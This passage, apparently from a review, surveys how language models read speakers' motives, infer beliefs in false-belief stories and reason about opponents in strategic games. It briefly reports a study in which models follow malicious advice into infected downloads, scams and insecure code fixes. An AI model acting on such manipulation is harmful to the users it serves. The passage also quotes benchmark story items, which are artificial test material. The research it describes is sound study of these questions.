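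A single number can represent the speaker's aim. Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, set the informant's exponent, the counterpart of α, to 1 for a teacher and −1 for a misleader. One pass of that calculation gives the blue square a probability of 3/7 when the speaker is a misleader. This is above 1/3 because a speaker with an exponent of −1 still sometimes says "circle".

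The researchers also tested the idea on people. An informant, acting as either a teacher or a misleader, saw a hidden ship one, two or three windows long and showed a learner two of the three windows. The learner then bet on whether the third held ship or water. Teachers with the longest ship showed both ends 98% of the time, which meant the middle had to be ship too, while misleaders hid an end 99% of the time. Learners put a probability of 0.87 on the right answer with a teacher and 0.51 with a misleader, about what they would have scored by never betting. They still interpreted ambiguous displays differently in the two conditions, in the direction the model predicts. In a second experiment, learners weren't told whether their informant was a teacher or a misleader. They still rated teachers as more helpful, at 3.9 against −2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the researchers excluded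 about a third of the pairs for misunderstanding the game.

Even outright lies can carry information. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) analyses speakers who lie whenever the truth would not favour them. A listener who knows which states would lead such a speaker to make a given claim can conclude that one of those states is true, even if the claim is false. But it is hard to know a speaker that well. Experiments in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* found that people choosing between misleading and merely uninformative messages consider how suspicious the receiver is likely to be. How likely an adversary is to give a particular clue therefore depends on what it expects the listener to think, so "reactive" interpretation already involves predicting how an opponent chooses its actions.

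### Reading a cooperative speaker

Most tests of how language models interpret clues avoid this problem by making the speaker helpful. One example is Cooperative RSA, the game in which o3 outscored DeepSeek V3.2. Wang and colleagues built it mainly as training material. Both players see a list of objects that differ in features such as wet or dry. Each turn, the speaker reveals one feature of the target object, and the listener names the objects that remain possible. The pair fails if the listener ever rules out the target.

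In the worked example, there are eight objects, three of them circles, and the target is the dry, blue, smooth circle. The speaker says "circle". A literal listener keeps all three circles as candidates, but a rational listener rules out the dry, blue, rough circle because the speaker would have said "rough" for that one. The rational listener then needs only one more word, "dry", to identify the target, while a literal listener would need two more.

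The listener rules out the rough circle because of a small difference in probability. Under the paper's formulas, "rough" would have given the rough circle a probability of 0.34, and "circle" gives it 0.30. A human speaker could easily pick either word, and a listener that has ruled out the object can't restore it. The ordinary RSA listener would only lower that object's probability, so it could still correct a mistake.

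The scoring also favours players who follow the calculation exactly. If rational players need m turns, the target has n features and the pair takes T turns, the reward is close to ((n − T)/(n − m))² when T is greater than m and (T/m)² when T is less than m. With m = 3 and n = 5, finishing in three turns earns 1, in four turns 0.25 and in two turns 0.44, so a pair that finishes a turn early, by luck or by sharper inference, loses more than half the reward.

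Neither o3 nor DeepSeek V3.2 did particularly well under this scoring. o3 may have scored higher partly because it agreed more closely with the formula, not only because it gave or interpreted clues better.

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately as speakers and listeners. It uses a party game in which the speaker sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue to help the listener guess it. For 70 on a scale from "hot" to "cold", one person wrote "early winter", and the average human guess was 76. Across 100 such problems, the largest models were nearly as accurate as people at guessing the number, and the guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Adding an explicit RSA calculation did not significantly improve the models' guesses, but it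 did improve their clues.

### Do models allow for the speaker's motives?

Researchers have extended RSA to speakers with other goals. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), for instance, adds a variable for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used a related model in which the speaker values each thing the listener might do at

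λ × (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's reward)

where λ is the speaker's benevolence. At λ = 0 the speaker is selfish rather than hostile, and becomes an opponent only where the speaker's gain is the listener's loss.

The researchers described someone recommending a product, treatment or investment, and varied how close that person was to the listener and how much they stood to earn, up to $1,000. They asked each language model how trustworthy the person was, how attractive the payment was and how good the product was likely to be. Then they compared the third answer with the one the formula predicts from the first two. GPT-4o's answers correlated 0.91 with the formula's predictions. The reasoning models did worse, with correlations of 0.71 for o1 and an average of only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. R1's correlation was 0.79 when the model was the one receiving the advice and −0.14 when it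 was helping a user who had received it.

On 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B all fell below 0.2. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the best result to 0.31. Longer transcripts generally gave worse results, so distraction probably explains part of the drop. But every speaker in this test was a paid promoter, so motives may have varied less than in the invented scenarios, which would have lowered the correlation even for a careful reader.

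Newer models still follow bad advice. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among infected websites, picking the best deal while avoiding a scam, or choosing the code change that fixes a security hole. GPT-5, which had the right answers, offered suggestions. On average, the models succeeded about 71% of the time alone, 91% with helpful advice and about 31% with malicious advice.

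The researchers then asked the models to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1 before acting. In every model, the average rating was below zero for malicious advice and above zero for helpful advice. So the models could often tell that a suggestion was bad, yet they tended to follow it in the main experiment, where they weren't asked to rate it. They seem to have failed to use their interpretation of the advice, rather than been unable to form one. A program that used the models' own ratings to continually estimate the adviser's usefulness restored performance to roughly its level without advice. A listener who had worked out the adviser's aim could in principle do even better by using the bad suggestions to rule out options.

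Resistance alone is a poor measure of this skill, because a model that ignores everybody will also resist manipulation. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, had simulated users challenge seven models both when the model was wrong and when it was right. They compared H, the share of correct challenges to which a model gave in, with F, the share of incorrect ones, using a standard measure of discrimination:

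d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. In an invented example, a model that gives in to 90% of correct challenges and 80% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 0.44. A model that gives in to 50% of correct challenges and 5% of incorrect ones has a d′ of 1.64, even though it rejects half of the correct challenges.

Only the two GPT-6 models, Luna and Luna Pro, were good at telling the two kinds of challenge apart. The other five were small or older models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2, so the result suggests progress more than a lasting weakness. Citing a source that the model couldn't check made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four worse at telling the challenges apart. Telling them apart is only indirect evidence that a model reads the user's motives, because a model can give in more readily where it was wrong because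 it was less sure of its answer, without having thought about the user.

### From actions to beliefs and preferences

Actions are also clues to what an opponent believes and wants. If Harold walks north at lunchtime, he probably believes the food truck is in the north lot, but he may know it has moved and want to go to the library instead. Because one action can fit several combinations of belief and desire, an observer usually has to know or assume one to infer the other. An opponent may also choose an action because of what it will suggest to the observer.

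GPT-5.4 did badly at this in the two-choice game that Xie and colleagues used. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, by Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues, looks instead for steadier traits, such as greed and risk aversion, in how people play repeated games. Inferring a motive can help to predict what the same person will do in a different game, where a tally of past moves may be useless.

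Negotiation provides a more detailed test, since each offer hints at what the other side values. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, represented a negotiator's preferences as

U(offer) = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ(offer)

where Wᵢ is the importance of issue i, such as the destination of a holiday, and Vᵢ is how much the negotiator likes the option on offer. Eight language models read the offers from 60 negotiations between programs, each with at most 20 rounds, and estimated all the weights and values.

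For comparison, the researchers used two counting rules. The simpler one, Frequentist, raises an issue's estimated importance whenever its option stays the same from one offer to the next. The increase gets smaller as the deadline approaches. The rule also scores each option by how often it appears. If someone proposes Paris with a hotel, then Paris with a hostel, then Paris with a caravan, the rule rates the destination as more important than the accommodation. The other rule, Scientist, compares groups of offers to reduce noise.

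The table averages the published results over the five negotiation topics. A rank correlation of 1 means a method ranked all possible deals in the negotiator's true order of preference. The error is the typical gap between estimated and true value on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Rank correlation, all topics | Rank correlation, Island topic | Error, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist (counting rule) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
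| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Scientist (counting rule) | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that the language models generally outperform the counting rules on most topics. The averages don't support this for ranking, where the simplest rule comes first, though its lead depends on Island, the topic with the sharpest conflict of interests. Some models, especially Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were better at estimating how much each deal was worth.

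The prompt gave the models part of the interpretation, stating that early offers reflect true ideals, later ones show concessions, and an issue that rarely changes is important. In Bayesian terms, the models received the likelihood and only had to apply it. This advice suited the programs making the offers, which used concession strategies. But a negotiator who refuses to budge on a trivial issue, in order to trade it later for a large concession, would make the counting rule overestimate that issue's importance, and could do the same to a model that follows the prompt. The results show that models from 2024 and 2025 could infer preferences from fairly straightforward offers about as well as simple counting could. They don't show whether the models could have worked out for themselves how the other side was bargaining.

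### Choosing what to ask

All these listeners take the clues that come. A player who can ask questions has to decide which clue would be worth having, and that takes a forecast of the possible answers. If a yes-or-no question will get "yes" with probability p, and the answer is truthful, it yields on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight equally likely objects, a question that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, and three such questions always find the target. "Is it the dog?" yields only 0.54 bits, because the answer will probably be "no" and leave seven objects. Twenty perfect splits could distinguish about a million possibilities.

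Wang and colleagues tested o3 and DeepSeek V3.2 on two games in which the player has to work out a hidden answer within 20 rounds. In 20 Questions, the player identifies an object by asking yes-or-no questions, and the models had a moderate win rate. In Guess My City, the answer comes from a fixed set of cities and the player may also ask open questions. Both models won nearly every game. The researchers attribute the difference partly to rare words in 20 Questions that people also find hard. A win rate therefore depends on vocabulary as well as on the choice of questions. A better measure would compare the information each question was expected to yield with the expected yield of the best question available at that point.

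The player answering has no reason to mislead in either game. Asking is harder when the answerer has such a reason, because the question can reveal what the asker suspects and the answer may be false. Asking can also help a player influence someone later. In the persuasion game MindGames, a player can ask what the target values before deciding what to tell them. A player chooses a question for its expected result, so asking counts as proactive under Wang and colleagues' distinction, even though its purpose is to improve interpretation.

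## Story tests of whether a model tracks beliefs

In a live game, it is hard to check what a model has inferred about another player because nobody can look up what that player believes. In a story, the writer decides what each character has seen, and so what the character should believe. For this reason, most tests of theory of mind in language models are short stories followed by questions.

### The Sally-Anne task and its controls

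The best-known story comes from a 1985 experiment with children by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Sally falsely believes it is still in the basket, so the correct answer differs from the marble's real location. If her belief were true, anyone who knew where the marble was could answer without considering Sally.

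A correct answer to that question alone proves little, so careful tests add further questions and versions of the story.

| Question or version | Right answer | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: where will Sally look? | Basket | Naming the marble's real location |
| Reality: where is the marble now? | Box | Saying "basket" because of missing the move |
| Memory: where was it at the start? | Basket | Failing the belief question through forgetting |
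| True belief: Sally watches the move. Where will she look? | Box | Always naming the first location |
| Reversed: the marble starts in the box. Where will Sally look? | Box | Preferring the word "basket" |
| Second-order: Sally secretly watches through a window. Where does Anne think Sally will look? | Basket | Giving Sally's own belief instead of Anne's belief about it |

Some shortcuts still pass all of these tests. One is to name the first location if Sally was out of the room during the move, and the last location otherwise. This rule correctly answers every question in the table about where Sally will look, and even the second-order question, although it treats being out of the room as not knowing about the move. To detect this, a tester has to separate the two, for example by asking where Sally herself will look after she watches the move through the window.

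The wording of a higher-order question also shows how many layers of belief it involves, a hint that a poker player doesn't get. Wagner and colleagues asked models what order of reasoning the questions in two false-belief benchmarks required. GPT-3.5 struggled, but GPT-4o was nearly perfect.

### Early passes and small alterations

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested language models on 40 classic false-belief tasks. OpenAI's first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40% of them, roughly as many as children of three and a half. The January 2022 version solved 70%, like six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Kosinski argued that either the models had theory of mind, or the tests that psychologists had long used on children didn't measure it.

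One of the tasks resembles the Smarties test that Lupu and colleagues adapted for Decrypto. In this task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label. When GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed this story and another in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The changes removed the character's reason to hold a false belief, but GPT-3.5 still gave nearly the same answers.

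| Story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the old answer |
|---|---|
| **Popcorn bag, original** | 99% "chocolate" (correct) |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it is popcorn, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| **Moved cat, original** | 98% "basket" (correct) |
| Both containers are transparent | 94% |
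| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved it | 99% |

Some of these stories are fairer tests than others. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, so no obvious word completes the sentence correctly. The story about Mark is confusing because it says that neither man knows what happened while they were away, even though one of them did it. But a wrong answer is hard to excuse when Sam filled the bag herself, or in the story with the phone call.

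Small formatting changes could also change the answers. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 correctly continued "She loves eating" with "popcorn", at 58% probability. Ullman had first reported a wrong answer, "chocolate", and traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many passes. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody would say it has learned 99% of multiplication. It has probably memorised the small ones. The argument is good when the altered story needs the same skill as the original, but the transparent-bag story also requires knowing that people can see through clear plastic.

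Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) ran stress tests on a wider set of tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues. In one story, an engineer finds a hard drive whose label, "confusingly", reads "video files". Her boss tells her that it holds audio and to ignore the label, and then she reads the label. Models again failed on altered items, and the researchers concluded that shallow rules of thumb could explain the earlier successes.

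*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version Kosinski eventually published, used much stricter tests. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each task had a false-belief story, three true-belief controls and a reversed version of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered all 16 of the task's prompts correctly, and there were 640 prompts in total. GPT-3.5, which had previously matched nine-year-olds, solved 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, similar to six-year-olds.

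All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap between those two models. If mistakes were independent, a model would need about 90% accuracy on individual answers to solve 20% of tasks, and about 98% to solve 75%. But mistakes probably weren't independent, since a model that ignores what the character can see would fail the same controls repeatedly. Strict scoring is meant to expose this kind of repeated failure.

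*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found GPT-4 at or above the human level on false beliefs. GPT-4 did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing the relevant fact, while Llama 2 did better than the human participants. Follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 scored well because it tended to assume that people don't know things, which is the right answer in a faux pas story. GPT-4 had a better grasp of the stories than Llama 2 despite its lower score. It could infer what the speaker knew but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion.

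### Where newer models stand

Standard false-belief stories no longer separate strong models from each other. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) turned 46 kinds of psychological task into 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English and tested 22 models on them. Llama 2, from July 2023, got between 45% and 55% right. GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%. On the types of task that earlier benchmarks covered, a question's average accuracy across models was most often between 90% and 100%, even with the weak models included.

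The models did poorly on questions about what another person sees, with a median score of about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know task, which tests a skill children master early: judging whether someone who hasn't seen something can know about it. Tong and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that models imitate theory of mind through language patterns, without the grounding in perception that children have.

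The study's design is a reason to treat that conclusion with caution. Models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, a severe restriction for puzzles about spatial layout. Of the 500 perception questions, 300 came from five templates with the nouns swapped, so misreading a few layouts could sharply lower a model's score for the whole category. Models also did worse on second-order beliefs than on first-order ones, but before the final revision two human annotators agreed on only 72% of the second-order story questions, against 96% for simple changes of location. GPT-5.1 had an advantage because it wrote most of the stories, and the researchers revised or discarded questions where its answers differed from the annotators'.

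Generated tests take a different approach and look for stories that a particular model gets wrong. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, built a system called ExploreToM, which works in four steps:

1. A language model suggests a setting, such as a kitchen with Anne, Beth, Charles and an apple.
2. A program strings together actions. People enter, leave, move things, salt the apple or tell each other about it, sometimes with a secret witness or someone distracted by a phone.
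3. The program records what each person knows after every action, and derives questions and answers from the record. They cover beliefs, beliefs about beliefs, the current state and earlier states.
4. A search procedure keeps extending the stories on which the model being tested does worst.

The answers are reliable because they come from the record, not from a language model. A human check confirmed 99 out of 100 answers.

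ExploreToM's headline results were 9% accuracy for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. These were each model's lowest scores among 18 sets of stories selected for difficulty. On a random sample of 1,000 belief questions from the stories selected to be hard for it, GPT-4o got 61% right. It scored 58% when the characters' answers would have differed, but only 37% when everyone in the story would have given the same answer and keeping track of the facts was enough. The other two models showed the same pattern. So a large part of what ExploreToM exposed was difficulty in following events, not specifically in tracking beliefs.

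Newer models do much better on stories of this type. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compares question-and-answer versions with a task in which models act to create beliefs. A model passed an item only if it answered every question about the story correctly. By the paper's published counts for 440 false-belief items, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84%, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each passed 81%, and GPT-5 passed 77%. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, passed 10%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from Sclar and colleagues, who searched for hard stories. But the large gap between Haiku and the 2025 models on identical items shows progress.

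### Passing and failing for the wrong reasons

Models may have seen the tests before. The classic stories and many later variations are public, and *Understanding Large Language Models* notes that GPT-4's training data probably included them. Writing new stories helps for a while. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe another problem, which they call "training away". A company can update a closed model on the examples it failed, which raises the model's score without changing how it works, like adding an entry to a lookup table after every mistake. They recommend testing openly available models that don't change.

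A model can answer questions about a new story correctly without tracking beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne seeing. A model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Training on belief stories may also teach a model the form of the test. After training on ExploreToM's stories, Llama 3.1 8B went from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older benchmark of similar short stories, but from 0.3% to 0.2% on FANToM, which uses long conversations. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to its length, since they had trained the model only on short texts. But the trained model also played Decrypto no better than the original did, even though Decrypto's hints are only a few words long.

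A model that handles beliefs well can still fail a story test because of the test's other demands. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time to find where models went wrong. The results suggest that models often missed the step from seeing a clear container to recognising what is in it. This gap in common sense about objects would produce the same wrong answer as a failure to reason about Sam. Hu and colleagues report that the human participants of Strachan and colleagues also did worse on altered stories, though still significantly better than the models. A test therefore needs control questions for its other demands, such as "What can you see through clear plastic?", and measured human scores instead of the assumption that people would get everything right.

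Putting a scene into words can also make the test easier. A child watching puppets has to notice that Sally can't see the basket, but a written story often states such facts, as in "She cannot see what is inside the bag," so the model doesn't have to infer them. When Sclar and colleagues had a language model turn their bare plots into natural prose, accuracy rose by 12 points, partly because the prose sometimes stated what the characters knew.

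A story's wording can also mislead. Readers expect a writer to mention only what matters, so saying that Sam can't smell or taste the contents of the transparent bag suggests that she must rely on the label. The word "confusingly" in the hard-drive story suggests that someone will be confused. Shapira and colleagues suspected that training models to be cooperative makes them pay too much attention to the false label. In a game, the player has to work out what the opponent has noticed without such hints, so a story score could overstate or understate how well a model would play.

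### Same answers or same computation?

Even a perfect test would leave open what a pass means. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two definitions of theory of mind. Write A for the actions that someone observes, M for the mental states that a person infers from them, and f for the computation that leads from one to the other:

- Person: f(A) = M
- Model: f′(A) = M′

Under one definition, a model has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people, and under another, it must reach them in the same way. Many psychologists add that people reach their answers using a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which lets them infer the beliefs and desires behind the actions they see. The positive and negative findings can both be right. Hu and colleagues observe that most of the positive ones use the first definition, while most of the negative ones come from altered stories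 designed to test the second.

How a model reaches its answers matters because no test covers every situation in which it needs to predict people correctly. If a model did predict correctly in all of them, its method would make no practical difference, since answers are what users and opponents encounter. Hu and colleagues compare such tests to the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a red dot on its own forehead seems to recognise itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognised itself, or that the test is useless for animals. This is also an answer to Kosinski's dilemma, because a test can be valid for children and still fail to show the same ability in a machine.

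In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a related request. They want researchers to study language models the way others study animals and children, by ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one by one and building a case from several kinds of evidence.

However, requiring a model to use the same computation as humans may be too strict, since it could have a sound theory of minds that differs from ours. Its ability to deal with an unfamiliar opponent depends on whether it has one general theory, humanlike or not, because a collection of separate habits may fail as soon as the situation looks different.

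### GPT-4o with fruit and films

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for a theory of mind, whether or not it resembled the human one. They checked whether the theory was coherent (it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically), abstract (it carries over to new settings) and consistent (its explanations match its predictions).

In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what is really in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruits he likes, and asks which one he will open. The researchers ran all 243 combinations and compared the answers with a simple model of a rational person, who walks to the basket only if he expects to find fruit he likes there and none in the box.

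The second setting has the same structure. Someone at a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each film is action, romance or both. The drawback is waiting instead of walking. GPT-4o's answers matched the rational model's in 87% of the fruit cases and 60% of the film cases.

These percentages need a baseline. The rational model chooses the easy option, the box or the earlier film, in 85% of cases, so a program that always named it would score 85% in both settings. The published figures also allow a more informative breakdown:

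| GPT-4o's predictions | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the costly option when the rational model did (36 cases) | 34 | 36 |
| Chose the costly option when the rational model did not (207 cases) | 29 | 97 |
| Overall agreement | 87% | 60% |

So GPT-4o didn't just name the box every time. It predicted that Jason would cross the room in nearly all the cases where he should. With films, it predicted waiting in every case where waiting was worthwhile, but also in almost half the cases where the rational model didn't.

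Some of those extra predictions are defensible, because the settings aren't quite equivalent. Someone who likes only apples can take an apple from a mixed box, but someone who likes only action can't skip the romance in a mixed film, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. Someone who likes both genres might also wait for a film that has both. By a count of the combinations, these reasons could justify at most 36 of the 97. The rest still suggest that GPT-4o didn't treat waiting as a drawback the way it did walking.

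Muchovej and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's probabilities directly between the two settings, which doesn't require assuming that the rational model is right. The correlation was only 0.48 for its predictions of actions. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs and desires from an action, the correlation was fairly high for beliefs (0.78) but very low for desires (0.18).

In the consistency test, GPT-4o saw an action, inferred the mental states behind it, and then predicted an action from those states. If it used the same theory for both steps, its prediction should match the original action. Because the test used both actions equally often, picking mental states at random would succeed half the time. When GPT-4o had to infer beliefs and desires together, it succeeded in 56% of cases with fruit and 89% with films. The fruit result is barely better than chance, though each setting had only 18 combinations.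 When it had to infer only a belief, it succeeded in 78% of cases with fruit and 81% with films. A perfect score on this version may have been impossible, because someone who likes both fruits has no reason to cross the room, whatever he believes.

In GPT-4o, interpreting an opponent and predicting one seem to have been partly separate skills, so good interpretation would not guarantee good prediction. In a player with a single theory of minds, both skills would draw on the same knowledge and should improve together.

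The paper has a broad title but tested only GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers expect other models to behave similarly but tested none, and they tested no people. They say that correlations between the settings should be close to 1, but people might well feel differently about a walk and a wait too. The experiment shows well enough that GPT-4o lacked a fully general theory. It doesn't show how far GPT-4o fell short of an ordinary person, and later models may have come closer.

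### Looking inside the model

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it produced them, so some researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Jamali and colleagues gave language models stories designed for experiments that recorded single neurons in people. Jamali and colleagues found that the models' activations carried information about whether a character's belief was true or false.

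A model's activations can help show where it failed, which a test score can't. If the activations distinguish true from false beliefs but the answer is wrong, the information was available and the failure came later. If they don't make that distinction, telling the model to use it is unlikely to help.

But information can be present inside a model without affecting its answer. It may also reflect something simpler than belief, such as whether a character left the room. To show that a model uses a representation of belief, researchers would have to change that representation and check that the answers change accordingly, including in stories where a character is absent but informed, or present but unaware. Hu and colleagues add that looking inside a model doesn't settle how to define belief, because researchers still have to decide which internal pattern would count as one. They suggest taking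 candidates from formal models of human reasoning, such as the Rational Speech Act model or models that infer goals by assuming that people plan sensibly. Those models specify which quantities to look for and how they should combine to produce an action.

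## Predicting an opponent who is also predicting

An opponent may be predicting the player while the player predicts it, and may change its action as a result, whereas Sally in the false-belief test looks in the same place whatever the reader predicts. To predict such an opponent, the player has to work out what the opponent expects the player to do, which may depend on what the opponent thinks the player expects, and so on. Economists have two standard models of how many of these steps people take, level-k and cognitive hierarchy. Researchers now use both to measure how deeply language models reason about other players.

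### Guessing 0.8 of the average

In a game called the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time. The winner is the player whose number is closest to a fixed multiple of the average, such as 0.8 times the average.

A level-0 player ignores the others and picks any number, so level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects everybody else to be at level 0 and guesses 0.8 × 50 = 40. A level-2 player expects 40 from the others and guesses 32, and a level-3 player guesses 25.6. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give the general rule, where p is the multiple:

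guess at level k = 50 × pᵏ

The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the equilibrium. If everybody guesses 0, nobody can gain by guessing anything else.

A level-k player thinks that all the others are exactly one level lower. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels, which the model calls steps. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the guess at step k as

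sₖ = p × Σ gₖ(h) × sₕ

where gₖ(h) is the share of the others that the player expects to be at step h. The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, whose mean τ is the average number of steps in the population. With τ = 1.5, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. That gives an average of 44, so the player guesses 35.2 instead of 32. Further steps make less and less difference. Even the deepest thinker guesses about 31.7, because most of the others are still shallow.

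Guessing 0 is therefore a bad idea against ordinary players. Suppose five of the other ten players guess 50 and five guess 40. The table shows what happens to an eleventh player.

| Eleventh player's guess | Average of all 11 | Target (0.8 × average) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (level 1) | 44.5 | 35.6 | Six-way tie at 40 |
| 32 (level 2) | 43.8 | 35.1 | The eleventh player |
| 25.6 (level 3) | 43.2 | 34.6 | Those who guessed 40 |
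| 0 (equilibrium) | 40.9 | 32.7 | Those who guessed 40 |

The best depth is one step beyond the opponents, and a player who goes further loses to people who thought less.

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. They ran one tournament among more than 200 people and invited several language models to submit strategies for another. The people did better, mostly with allocations of intermediate sophistication, while the models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped. Players had a clear advantage over primitive strategies only if they reasoned to the depth the tournament required, and no further.

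### How deeply models guess

Most experiments use two-thirds instead of 0.8, so players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's guesses averaged 36.7 in the economist Rosemarie Nagel's classic experiment. Two-thirds of that average is about 24.5, so a level-2 guess would have been close to the target.

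Models tend to guess lower than people in beauty contests, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between people and models. Teo cites an experiment in which models guessed around 18 and people 37. Economists often call the lower guess more sophisticated, but whether it is better depends on who else is playing.

Kader and Lee asked six models for 100 answers each and estimated τ from the distribution of their guesses. They also used a version with a multiple of 4/3, where the guesses at successive levels are 50, 66.7, 88.9 and 100. A third set of experiments used two-player guessing games in which each player has a different multiple and range. The last three models in the table are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering.

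| Player | τ, two-thirds of the average | τ, four-thirds of the average | τ, two-player guessing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |

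The reasoning models generally show more depth, but in the middle column, where players have to reason upwards, five of the six models showed none. A player who understands the game should find this about as easy as reasoning downwards. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions in which the numbers fall. In another of their games, players request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. People reasoned just over three steps in this game and outperformed most of the models.

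The estimates are also unstable. The estimated τ for people is 0.00 in the standard game but 3.01 in a version that didn't specify the number of players, though the data for that version came from a different group. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate is 4.00, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 4.23.

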